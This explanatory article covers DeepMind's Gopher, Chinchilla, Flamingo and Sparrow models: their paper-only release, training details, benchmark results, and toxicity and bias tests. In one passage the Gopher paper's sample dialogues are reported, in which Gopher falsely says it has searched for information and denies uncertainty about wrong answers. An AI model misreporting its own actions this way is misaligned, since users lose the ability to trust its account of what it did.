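# DeepMind's unreleased large models of 2021 and 2022: Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow

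## The four models and the ways a laboratory can release one

Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow are four artificial intelligence systems that the London company DeepMind described between December 2021 and September 2022. Gopher and Chinchilla are large language models, the kind of program that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Flamingo is a language model that can also take in pictures and video, and Sparrow is an experimental chatbot. All four were among the strongest systems of their kind at the time. DeepMind gave each a paper-only release, meaning that it published a long technical paper describing the model and its results but gave outsiders neither the model nor any way to query it.

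### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced Gopher, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text X is the product of these predictions:

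P(X) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) × …

Here X₁ is the first token, and each later factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. To generate text, a computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Translation, question answering and conversation can all be framed as predicting the next token, so one network can do many jobs. The training objective fits these jobs only loosely because, as Rae and colleagues point out, it covers everything in a text, and a user cares about only some of it.

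The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training starts from random values, runs the network over a huge collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The values at the end of training are the weights. Gopher has 280 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights fill about 560 gigabytes. The chips that DeepMind used had 16 gibibytes of memory per core, so holding the weights alone takes more than thirty cores. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Without a copy, they would have to train a new model from the beginning, even with a good paper to follow.

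Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, use a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, with two used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 5.9 × 10²³. The two models took about the same amount of computation to train, although Chinchilla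 is a quarter of Gopher's size.

There are two main ways to adapt a trained model to a particular task. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task, often thousands of them, which changes the weights. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights. The user puts a handful of worked examples into the input, followed by a new case. If the input lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the fourth translation. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, brought few-shot prompting to wide attention. The technique also made access to a model more useful, because anyone who can type into a large language model can adapt it to a new purpose, good or bad, without owning training equipment.

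Researchers in 2021 and 2022 relied heavily on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to compare models. It is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including high-school chemistry, astronomy and clinical knowledge. The model assigns a probability to each of four possible answers, and the most probable one counts as its choice. Random guessing would score 25%. Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher and the best result reported by then. The public models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of DeepMind's four, so scores from 2022 don't show what AI can do now.

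### DeepMind in 2021

DeepMind began in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, according to a TIME profile of Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. By 2021 it was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It had become known for two systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind made AlphaFold freely available, so it had no general habit of keeping its best work to itself.

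In 2021 DeepMind and Google were sister companies, and Google had its own AI research teams, which built their own language models. DeepMind did not merge with the best known of these teams, Google Brain, until 2023. Language was not one of DeepMind's strengths, and it built Gopher to catch up. Kahn (2021), in the Fortune article *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, noted that DeepMind had done far less work in the area than OpenAI or the research arms of Facebook, Microsoft and Google.

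DeepMind also had no consumer product. Techzine, reporting on DeepMind's 2020 accounts, said the company sold nothing directly to consumers or outside businesses and that its customers were Alphabet and Alphabet's subsidiaries. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, turnover rose from £265.5 million in 2019 to £826.2 million in 2020, at a company with just over 1,000 employees.

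A laboratory funded by its parent does not need to sell access to a model to pay for it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, told Kahn that making money from Gopher was "not the focus right now". With that funding, DeepMind gave up less income by holding a model back than a company with customers to win would have. This does not prove that money decided whether DeepMind released its models, and DeepMind gave other reasons.

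DeepMind set its own research agenda but was not fully independent of Alphabet. For years it sought a separate legal structure that would keep any single corporation from controlling its AI. Alphabet ended talks about that structure in 2021, according to TIME, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### From open weights to a paper alone

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Restricting access gives the developer more control over misuse, but it lets fewer people audit and study the model and keeps power within a few rich companies. Developers of language models had four practical choices from 2020 to 2022.

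A developer can let people download the weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it, study its internal workings and switch off its safety filters, and the developer cannot reliably take it back. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the company released its OPT models this way on 3 May 2022, but gave the largest, OPT-175B, which is the size of GPT-3, only to researchers who applied and agreed to a noncommercial licence. Such restrictions are weak because one researcher can pass the weights to another. Solaiman gives an example of how quickly a release plan can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days. Solaiman reserves the term "fully open" for systems whose developers also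 release the other components, including the training data, as the volunteer collective EleutherAI did with its GPT-J model.

An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send text to a model and get text back while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, at first as a private beta with selected customers. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights. The income would help pay for its research, smaller businesses could use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and the company could respond to misuse. The third reason is the safety argument. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and could cut off a customer who used the model for spam or harassment, but a developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

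What outsiders can learn through an API depends on what the developer allows. Some APIs permit only queries, while others also let customers fine-tune the model. Queries alone can reveal details the developer hasn't published. Solaiman notes that people could use EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. Allowing queries also exposes a model to some attacks.

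In a restricted trial, which is narrower still, a limited number of people try a few set tasks through an app or a web page. Google, DeepMind's sister company, chose this for its conversational model LaMDA. Its AI Test Kitchen app started to reach small groups of users in the United States on 25 August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* (Chung, 2022) describes the three demonstrations available when the app reached Australia that October. In the first, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to imagine exploring it. In the second, it split a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation only about dogs, which tested whether the model would stay on the subject. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. A trial like this gives the developer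 feedback from strangers at little risk, but it is much less useful to independent researchers because they cannot choose their questions freely.

The last choice is to publish a paper without giving outsiders any way to use the model. DeepMind did this with Gopher on 8 December 2021. Solaiman puts Gopher in the fully closed category, next to Google's image generator Imagen, and notes that only the developer can do research on such a system. The public sees examples that the developer picks, which may make the model look better than it is.

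"Fully closed" is a good description of the Gopher model but a poor one of its publication. The category also includes systems whose existence is secret, whereas the Gopher paper describes the model's design, training data, test results and failures in more than a hundred pages. Solaiman's own framework counts a technical paper on the training process among the components that help others replicate a system. A paper-only release therefore withholds the model but may pass on much of the knowledge needed to build another. Whether that is cautious depends on who reads the paper and what they can afford to build.

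Other developers also withheld their large models. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for more of the closed systems than anyone else.

### The four systems

| System | Announced | Parameters | What it does | What DeepMind built it on |
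|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 280 billion | Continues text; answers questions and holds a conversation when prompted | Nothing earlier: a new model, with 300 billion tokens of training text |
| Chinchilla | 29 March 2022 | 70 billion | The same kinds of task as Gopher, with better results on most tests | Nothing earlier: a new model, with Gopher's compute budget and 1.4 trillion tokens |
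| Flamingo | 28 April 2022 | 80 billion | Takes in text mixed with images or video and replies in text | Chinchilla, plus a separate vision network |
| Sparrow | 22 September 2022 | 70 billion | Answers questions in dialogue and can look up evidence with Google Search | Chinchilla, plus further training on human judgements |

Gopher and Flamingo are each the largest member of a family. Rae and colleagues trained six Gopher models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, to see which abilities improve with size. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built three versions of Flamingo, with roughly 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters, each on a different size of Chinchilla. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained new layers that feed visual information into it.

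Unlike the other three models, Sparrow was designed as a dialogue agent. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started with Chinchilla and a written prompt that showed it how to behave in a conversation. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that a second model, fitted to people's judgements, scores highly. Some of those judgements concerned 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Although Sparrow was the only one of the four that looked like a product, DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) described it as a "research model and proof of concept".

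Flamingo contains Chinchilla's weights unchanged, and Sparrow's weights are an adjusted version of them. DeepMind could not have published Flamingo's weights without also publishing those of Chinchilla, its best language model, but it could have offered Flamingo through an API or a restricted trial without doing so.

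## What DeepMind published, what it kept and the reasons it gave

DeepMind withheld the weights, the training data and the software that prepared the data. But it published details that companies often keep private, including some of its own mistakes.

### What outsiders received

Gopher is a Transformer, the kind of neural network that almost all large language models use. Rae and colleagues report that it has 80 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers for every token. They based the design on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and name the two changes they made. They also give the dimensions of the five smaller models in the family, so a reader with less money could start by building one of those.

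They also give the hyperparameters, which are the settings engineers choose before training. One of these, the learning rate, controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Training can become unstable if the rate is too high and wastes computing time if it is too low. DeepMind raised Gopher's learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 1,500 steps, then lowered it tenfold over the rest of the run. Finding good values by trial and error is impractical for a model of this size because every attempt is a full training run, and DeepMind could not afford to train Gopher more than once. With the published values, a rival could start from settings that had already worked. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues list the size and shape of 50 models, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, which they used to work out how best to use a given amount of computing.

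The Gopher results cover 152 tasks. Where figures existed, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher's score with those of the best earlier language model, the best specialised system and human experts. They also published poor scores, such as 23.7% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

They also print conversations that went wrong. In one, Gopher gives three wrong answers in a row and then denies any uncertainty about them. In others, it falsely says it has searched for information, produces harmful text or contradicts itself. DeepMind selected the examples, which include both successes and failures, and reports that both were common.

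The most useful pages for a competitor may be an appendix called "Lessons Learned", because a laboratory could otherwise learn this sort of thing only by paying for large training runs. To save memory, DeepMind stored Gopher's parameters in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The corrections to a large model are tiny, and rounding can erase them. In bfloat16, 1 plus 0.003 is still 1. DeepMind tried to prevent this by rounding up or down at random, with odds that make the result right on average, but many parameters still went for many steps without changing. After tests on a model with 417 million parameters, the team fixed the problem by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters and applying the corrections to that copy. This matched the quality of full 32-bit training and ran about 1.4 times as fast. The fix came too late for Gopher,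 but DeepMind used it for Chinchilla, and anyone who read the appendix could use it from the start. DeepMind also warns there against Adafactor, a memory-saving training algorithm that worked well at 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7.1 billion.

### What DeepMind kept

A model card is a standard form, usually written for a model's users, that states the model's intended uses, intended users, test results and risks. In the Gopher card, Rae and colleagues give the primary intended users as "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." Hoffmann and colleagues repeat the line word for word in the Chinchilla card. This rules out both a public API and a public download, and neither card gives a date or condition for changing the decision.

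Alayrac and colleagues made no such statement about Flamingo, and the model card in the November 2022 version of their paper does not mention intended users or public access. In a checklist for the NeurIPS conference, they said they had not included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. They gave ownership, not safety, as the reason: "The code and the data are proprietary." On the same form, they said they had specified all the training details and reported that the largest run used 1,536 chips for 15 days.

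Glaese and colleagues designed Sparrow's rules to test a training method, and they warned that the rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author, separately explained why DeepMind was not deploying Sparrow.

DeepMind also did not release MassiveText, the 10.5-terabyte collection of English text used to train both Gopher and Chinchilla. Rae and colleagues report that 48% of the text used in Gopher's training came from web pages that DeepMind had gathered itself and 27% from books. The rest came from news articles, an existing web dataset called C4, computer code and Wikipedia. They also explain how they filtered out repetitive and low-quality pages and removed duplicates, and they trained small models to measure the gains from successive steps. Readers who wanted similar software would have to write it themselves, but the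 account is detailed enough for them to do so.

The paper includes a datasheet for MassiveText, with answers to standard questions about the dataset. The authors answered "No" when asked whether third parties would receive the dataset, whether the preprocessing software was available, and whether anyone had conducted an ethical review. Alayrac and colleagues gave the same three answers for each of Flamingo's new datasets, which held 43 million web pages, 312 million captioned images and 27 million captioned videos.

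The "No" on ethical review applies only to data collection, the part of the form where the question appears. DeepMind did examine the ethics of Gopher in other ways. The team measured the model's bias and toxicity, and it considered removing toxic text from the data but decided against it. Collecting the data still raised ethical questions, because, according to Gopher's model card, the data undoubtedly contained toxic and biased text and probably contained personal information. For Sparrow, an independent ethical review committee examined the study design, including what DeepMind paid the people who rated the answers, but this kind of review did not cover the people whose writing DeepMind collected.

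DeepMind gave no reason in the datasheet for withholding MassiveText. Copyright may have been one, since the collection includes books published as late as 2008 and more than a billion news documents. Safety is a less convincing explanation, because DeepMind called an up-to-date version of the dataset "relatively cheap to collect", so a company that could afford to train a model like Gopher could also afford to gather the text.

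DeepMind also held back the news that Gopher existed. The model card dates Gopher to December 2020, only six months after OpenAI opened its API for GPT-3 and a year before the paper came out. That date fits the training data, which includes web pages DeepMind gathered in November 2020. For about a year, outsiders trying to judge the pace of progress didn't know that DeepMind had a language model considerably larger than GPT-3.

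The card gives no reason for the gap. DeepMind may have waited partly out of caution and partly because the work took time, since there were 152 tasks to run and several of the tests date from 2021. Chinchilla's card gives March 2022, the same month as its paper. If the dates on the two cards mean the same thing, DeepMind had no fixed rule of waiting before it published.

### The case for dealing with harms later

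When DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, it promised to stay "cautious and thoughtful", which commits the company to little. The model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla are more specific. They bar using the models in downstream applications, meaning products or services built on them, "without further safety and fairness mitigations".

Since no outsider had a copy, that bar could restrict only DeepMind and its colleagues at Alphabet. Rae and colleagues had products in mind, because they accept a share of the responsibility for safety "in applications where Gopher is deployed". Keeping the model from the public therefore did not rule out using it in Google's services.

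Rae and colleagues give their fullest reasoning on when a developer should deal with a model's harms. This can happen during pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from its main text collection, or downstream, when someone adapts the finished model to a purpose. They think some harms should be dealt with in pre-training, including leaks of private information, which happen because models memorise parts of their training text. Privacy-preserving methods were far from ready for Gopher, as researchers had used them to pre-train a model of 340 million parameters and to fine-tune models of up to 1.5 billion, all far smaller.

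DeepMind's researchers argue that many other harms may be easier to handle downstream, partly because developers can make changes faster there. A developer can seldom afford to retrain a model like Gopher, so a mistake from pre-training lasts a long time. It can repeat cheaper downstream adjustments whenever facts or social values change or someone finds a better method.

Safe behaviour also depends on what a model is used for. A chatbot should avoid insults, but a translation program has to translate them accurately. An application may even use the same model to write answers and to catch toxic ones, so the model has to avoid producing toxic language but still recognise it. In the Gopher family, the larger models produced more toxic text when given toxic prompts, but they were also better at recognising it. Filtering toxic text out of the training data can make a model worse at detecting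 abuse, and can also remove harmless writing by or about marginalised groups.

Rae and colleagues list downstream measures that include fine-tuning, monitoring and "controlled or staged release strategies", in which a developer limits access or widens it gradually. The need for such measures is a good reason not to publish Gopher's weights. DeepMind had deliberately left toxic text in the training data and was relying on later work to deal with the effects, and anyone who downloaded the raw model could skip that work.

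The dependence of safety on the application is a weaker reason for giving no access at all. If safety depends on the application, a developer has to see the model in applications to find out which measures work, and DeepMind did not begin even a staged release of Gopher. It also withheld the smallest models in the family, which had 44 million and 117 million parameters, although OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. It is hard to see what harm someone could have done with the small Gopher models that they could not already do with GPT-2.

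Rae and colleagues add a caveat that any claim that a particular harm is best handled downstream is "empirical". If the downstream measures fail in practice, the mistakes stay until someone trains a new model. The evidence in 2021 was mixed. Instructions to be polite kept Gopher's replies to simple toxic questions from getting worse as the models grew. But when other DeepMind researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions, the version instructed to be polite insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes. Some of its replies mentioned the instruction and then broke it. On those results, DeepMind was right not to trust such instructions, the simplest downstream measure, and the caveat is a better reason for holding the model back than the main argument.

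### The ethics committee and the Chinchilla paper

DeepMind had an internal ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). TIME reported in January 2023 that its members came from all areas of the company and that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired it. The committee met regularly, and DeepMind's executive leaders made the final decision when its members disagreed.

The employees on the IRC could therefore raise objections but could not overrule the company's leaders. It is also unclear what protection the IRC offered against pressure from Alphabet. When TIME asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, Ibrahim said only that the issue had not come up yet. According to reports in 2014, Google agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind. Hassabis would neither confirm nor deny that this board existed, saying the matter was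 "all confidential".

Hassabis described one of the internal board's debates, about whether it would be unethical to publish the Chinchilla findings. Chinchilla had shown that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, so the same compute could produce a much better model. The risk was that less scrupulous companies would use the method to release more powerful systems without firm safeguards. DeepMind published the findings anyway. One of the reasons, Hassabis told TIME, was that "we weren't the only people to know". The article does not give the others.

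How good this reason is depends on who else had already made the same discovery, and Hassabis did not name anyone. Publication gave little to the companies that worried the board if they had already made it, but if only one or two careful laboratories had, everyone else learned of it through publication.

Some evidence suggests that the knowledge was not widespread. Hoffmann and colleagues compare Chinchilla with five of the largest models of the time, which came from Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind itself, and Microsoft with Nvidia. The five had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, and none had trained on more than 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion. This evidence is not conclusive, because large models take months to train and describe, and a laboratory could have known by early 2022 without yet having published a model based on that knowledge. But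 a laboratory that only suspected the result would still have gained from the paper, because Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 models to get their estimates, and readers got the results without running the experiments.

Hassabis's argument is stronger if read as a claim about timing. When several laboratories have made the same discovery, one of them will probably publish it before long, so silence from DeepMind would only have delayed its spread. Publication also allowed developers to waste less computing power and build smaller models, which are cheaper to run. But someone who shares the board's worry about careless competitors might value a delay of even a few months. The Effective Altruism Forum post *hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for avoiding hype but expresses sadness that it published Chinchilla, because the research advances what AI can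 do. Hassabis's answer shows that DeepMind could not have kept the discovery secret forever, but not that publishing in March 2022 was harmless.

The answer is consistent with withholding Chinchilla's weights. Other people knew the method, by Hassabis's account, but nobody else had the model, so releasing it would have added more to what outsiders could do than publishing the method did. Withholding the weights keeps the model from people who cannot afford to train a large one, such as a small group of spammers. It did nothing to reduce the board's worry, which was about companies, because those that can pay for a large training run can use the published method.

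DeepMind also applied this reasoning unevenly. If others already having something is a reason to share it, the case for giving researchers some access to Gopher grew during 2022. By May of that year, OpenAI's customers could query GPT-3 and researchers could apply for the weights of Meta's OPT-175B. Gopher had an advantage over older language models, having beaten the best of them on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison, but Chinchilla had overtaken it by then. DeepMind still offered no access, and by January 2023 Hassabis was instead suggesting that the industry's open publishing might soon have to end.

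### AlphaFold and the question of motive

By contrast, DeepMind openly released AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, in 2021, the year it announced Gopher. In the summer of 2022, between the Flamingo and Sparrow papers, it announced predictions for nearly all known proteins and again made the technology freely available, according to TIME. DeepMind says the program has helped hundreds of thousands of scientists work on problems such as malaria vaccines and antibiotic resistance.

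The policy was selective, and there is a reasonable safety case for treating AlphaFold differently from the language models. AlphaFold does one job, and nobody can prompt it to write propaganda or impersonate a person. But a narrow scientific tool can still be dangerous. The same TIME article mentions researchers who built an AI system to design drugs and found that it could easily be turned to making deadly chemicals.

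Commercial or reputational caution would also explain much of this conduct, because a language model could embarrass Google in public or compete with its search engine, and a protein program could do neither. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who left Google in 2022, gave a commercial explanation for Google as a whole in the news article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He said that "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams", though he was running a competing start-up by then. The IRC's records could help distinguish the motives, as could a case where they conflict, such as a decision on whether to launch a model with known safety flaws after a competitor had begun to threaten Google's business.

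## Gopher: a 280-billion-parameter model and a study of its failures

Rae and colleagues trained the six Gopher models on the same text and gave them the same tests. The larger models scored far higher on knowledge questions but hardly any higher on mathematics, and they were not reliably less biased.

### Six models and one collection of text

The models have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and only the largest is called Gopher. DeepMind trained each model on 300 billion tokens from MassiveText, its private 10.5-terabyte dataset. That is about an eighth of the dataset's tokens, though the fraction varied by source.

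| Source | Documents | Tokens available | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages DeepMind gathered | 604 million | 506 billion | 48% |
| Books | 4 million | 560 billion | 27% |
| C4, an existing web dataset | 361 million | 182 billion | 10% |
| News | 1.1 billion | 676 billion | 10% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 142 million | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 6 million | 4 billion | 2% |

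News is the largest source but supplied only a tenth of the training text. Training went through Wikipedia about one and a half times. The team set the shares of web pages, books, C4 and news by training models on seven mixtures and comparing how well the models predicted text from four test collections.

The web pages needed the most cleaning, which Rae and colleagues did mostly with simple rules. They dropped pages with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, pages with fewer than two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with", and pages that were repetitive. Some developers instead train a second program to keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or another trusted source. Rae and colleagues avoided this because it could filter out dialects and ways of writing that seldom appear in those sources.

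All six models were trained on the same amount of the same text, so a difference between their scores must come from size or from the extra computation a larger model needs for each token. Gopher and GPT-3 differ in both size and training data, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

A weakness of this design is that 300 billion tokens may be enough for a small model but too few for a large one. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the models' errors in predicting text fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, but Gopher did worse than the line predicted on many of the test collections. Rae and colleagues suggested that Gopher was under-trained or that the trend changes at that size. The Chinchilla paper later found that Gopher was much too large for its data, so these experiments probably understate what a well-trained model of 280 billion parameters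 could do.

DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. The parameters and the running totals that the training algorithm keeps for them took up 2.5 tebibytes. Memory was short even across so many chips, so 17% of the computing time went to recalculating intermediate results that did not fit. Rae and colleagues estimate the emissions at 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, somewhat more than a passenger jet's return flight between London and New York.

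### Large gains in knowledge

Of the 152 tasks, 124 had published scores from earlier language models, and Gopher beat the best earlier score on 100 of them. The earlier models included GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion). Gopher beat Megatron-Turing NLG on some tasks even though that model was almost twice its size, which suggests that Gopher's training data also helped.

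On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, Gopher averaged 60.0% after seeing five worked examples per subject. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the best earlier system, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions, had scored 48.9%. People recruited online averaged 34.5%, and experts in each subject would score an estimated 89.8%. Gopher closed a little over a third of the gap between GPT-3 and the experts. It did best in subjects that depend on knowledge, scoring 84.2% on world religions and 83.9% on high-school government and politics.

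These scores may be slightly too high. DeepMind removed training documents that closely resembled some of its older test sets but did not do this for MMLU, so some MMLU questions could have been in the training text. Rae and colleagues relied on the breadth of their tests, reasoning that a pattern across many tasks is unlikely to come from a few leaked answers.

The MMLU result also came sooner than forecasters expected. In September 2021, 73 people competing for prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted, on average, that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. DeepMind announced Gopher's score of 60.0% in December 2021, six months before the date of the forecast it beat. DeepMind had finished training Gopher a year before the announcement, so a model able to beat the June 2022 forecast already existed when the forecasters made it.

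The improvement was even larger in reading comprehension. On RACE-h, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams for high-school students in China, Gopher answered 71.6% correctly, against 47.9% for Megatron-Turing and 69.4% for people recruited online. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which makes it look as if the ability appeared suddenly with size.

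Part of that jump comes from the format of the test. Rae and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. When they left out the list and scored the full wording of each answer, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3, the smaller models did better and Gopher did worse, so the format may also explain some of Gopher's lead over earlier models. A much smaller system that other researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of RACE questions scored 90.5%, far above Gopher. Nobody had established whether that system had learned how to read or just the quirks of the test.

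The FEVER fact-checking test showed more clearly what extra size improved. In this test, a model decides whether a claim is true, false or impossible to judge from the available information. Gopher scored 77.5% with the relevant evidence, slightly above the best specialised system, and about 50% without it. Larger models had learned more facts and were better at telling true claims from false ones, but the ability to tell false claims from those that were impossible to judge stopped improving at around one billion parameters.

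### Mathematics and the limits of scale

Gopher beat the best of the smaller models in its family on all but 16 of the 152 tasks, and by more than 25% on 79 of them. Mathematics was the main exception. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, Gopher scored 25.0%, the same as guessing, while the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 28.0%. GPT-3 beat Gopher on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, though Gopher did better on elementary and college mathematics by only a few points.

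Rae and colleagues concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, scale alone was "unlikely" to lead to breakthroughs. They suggested the training objective might be responsible. A model can improve its predictions by memorising many separate facts, but mathematics is harder to compress this way. They did not rule out that models larger than Gopher would gain new reasoning abilities.

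The paper gives two other possible explanations for the weak results, neither related to the model's size. Gopher's vocabulary may have represented numbers badly, which Rae and colleagues suggest as a reason for its poor predictions of mathematical text. The software that prepared the text also turned superscripts into ordinary characters, so exponents looked the same as normal digits.

Results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were another reason for caution. Earlier families of models had become less accurate on it as they grew, which looked like a basic limit of language models. The Gopher models instead became more accurate with size, and Gopher reached 43.7% when given ten worked examples. Rae and colleagues remarked that it is generally hard to infer the limits of better models from existing ones, and this warning applies equally to their view of mathematics.

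That view dates from 2021, and language models have since become very good at mathematics. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold-medal score. By late 2026 AI systems had also settled research problems that had been open for decades. These results do not show that a larger Gopher would have succeeded, because developers now also train models to reason at length before they answer.

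### Measuring toxicity and bias

Rae and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial program that scores text from 0 to 1. Under its definition, a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers took about 10,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model continue every opening 25 times, and scored the continuations.

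The toxicity of larger models' text followed that of the prompt more closely, although the effect levelled off at about 7.1 billion parameters. Given a prompt that called an American politician a racist and a sexist, the smallest model drifted into a muddled passage about football and New York, while Gopher continued the attack fluently. This looks like a side effect of skill, because a model that is better at continuing text will also be better at continuing abuse. On average, the continuations were still less toxic than the prompts.

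Without a prompt, the models seldom produced toxic text, and model size made little difference. Gopher's unprompted text had an average toxicity score of 0.075, slightly below its training data's 0.098. The choice of data seemed to matter more than size. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained only on C4 produced less toxic text than the MassiveText models on most of the measures.

The team also tested whether the models could recognise toxicity in online comments that people had labelled. The score was the chance that a model rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The smaller models scored barely above 0.5 or below it, but Gopher reached about 0.76 after seeing 20 labelled examples. Specialised classifiers were still much better. Gopher was also unfair to some groups, as it tended to mark harmless comments about Muslims as toxic.

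For bias, the researchers looked at patterns over many outputs, since a single sentence about a female nurse proves nothing. One test gave the models openings such as "The plumber was a" for 76 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next:

bias = log(total probability of female words ÷ total probability of male words)

A positive score means a lean towards women, a negative score means a lean towards men, and zero means the model assigns both the same probability. Gopher leaned towards men for about two-thirds of the occupations, most strongly for carpenters and sheriffs, and towards women for dietitians and receptionists. The average strength of the lean did not vary consistently with model size.

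The measure was sensitive to the choice of words. Bias fell slightly as the models grew when the test sentence used "was", but not when it used "is". It was also much smaller when the team counted only the words "male" and "female". The lack of a clear trend may therefore reflect the test as much as the models, and the same paper warns against treating such tests as best practice.

The results were clearer for dialect, where all six models were worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in English associated with white Americans. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. DeepMind had tried to avoid filtering out dialects, but that could not make up for a shortage of writing in dialect in the data.

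### A chatbot made with a prompt

A raw language model writes a plausible continuation of its input instead of replying to it. When the researchers typed "What am I thinking?", Gopher continued with a first-person story about waking from a dream, or with a list of further questions.

To get Gopher to reply to messages, the researchers wrote a prompt of about 800 tokens. It described an assistant that was respectful, polite, inclusive and always truthful, then gave a sample conversation in which the researchers had written both sides. Software added each user message to the end of this text and let Gopher continue until it began to write the user's next message. The result, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, used the same weights as Gopher.

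The usual way to build a chatbot was to fine-tune a model on conversations, so the team tried that too. It searched its web pages for interview-style text in which two speakers took strict turns, and fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of it. People then talked to the chatbot and, at each turn, chose between replies from the fine-tuned and prompted versions. Over 1,400 ratings, they chose each about half the time, with a margin of error of four percentage points.

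This result surprised the researchers. The interviews gave the model examples of how people talk but didn't indicate which answers were honest or helpful, and the model could already follow the dialogue format from the prompt alone. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless for dialogue. The ratings only compared the two versions, so they don't show whether either was good.

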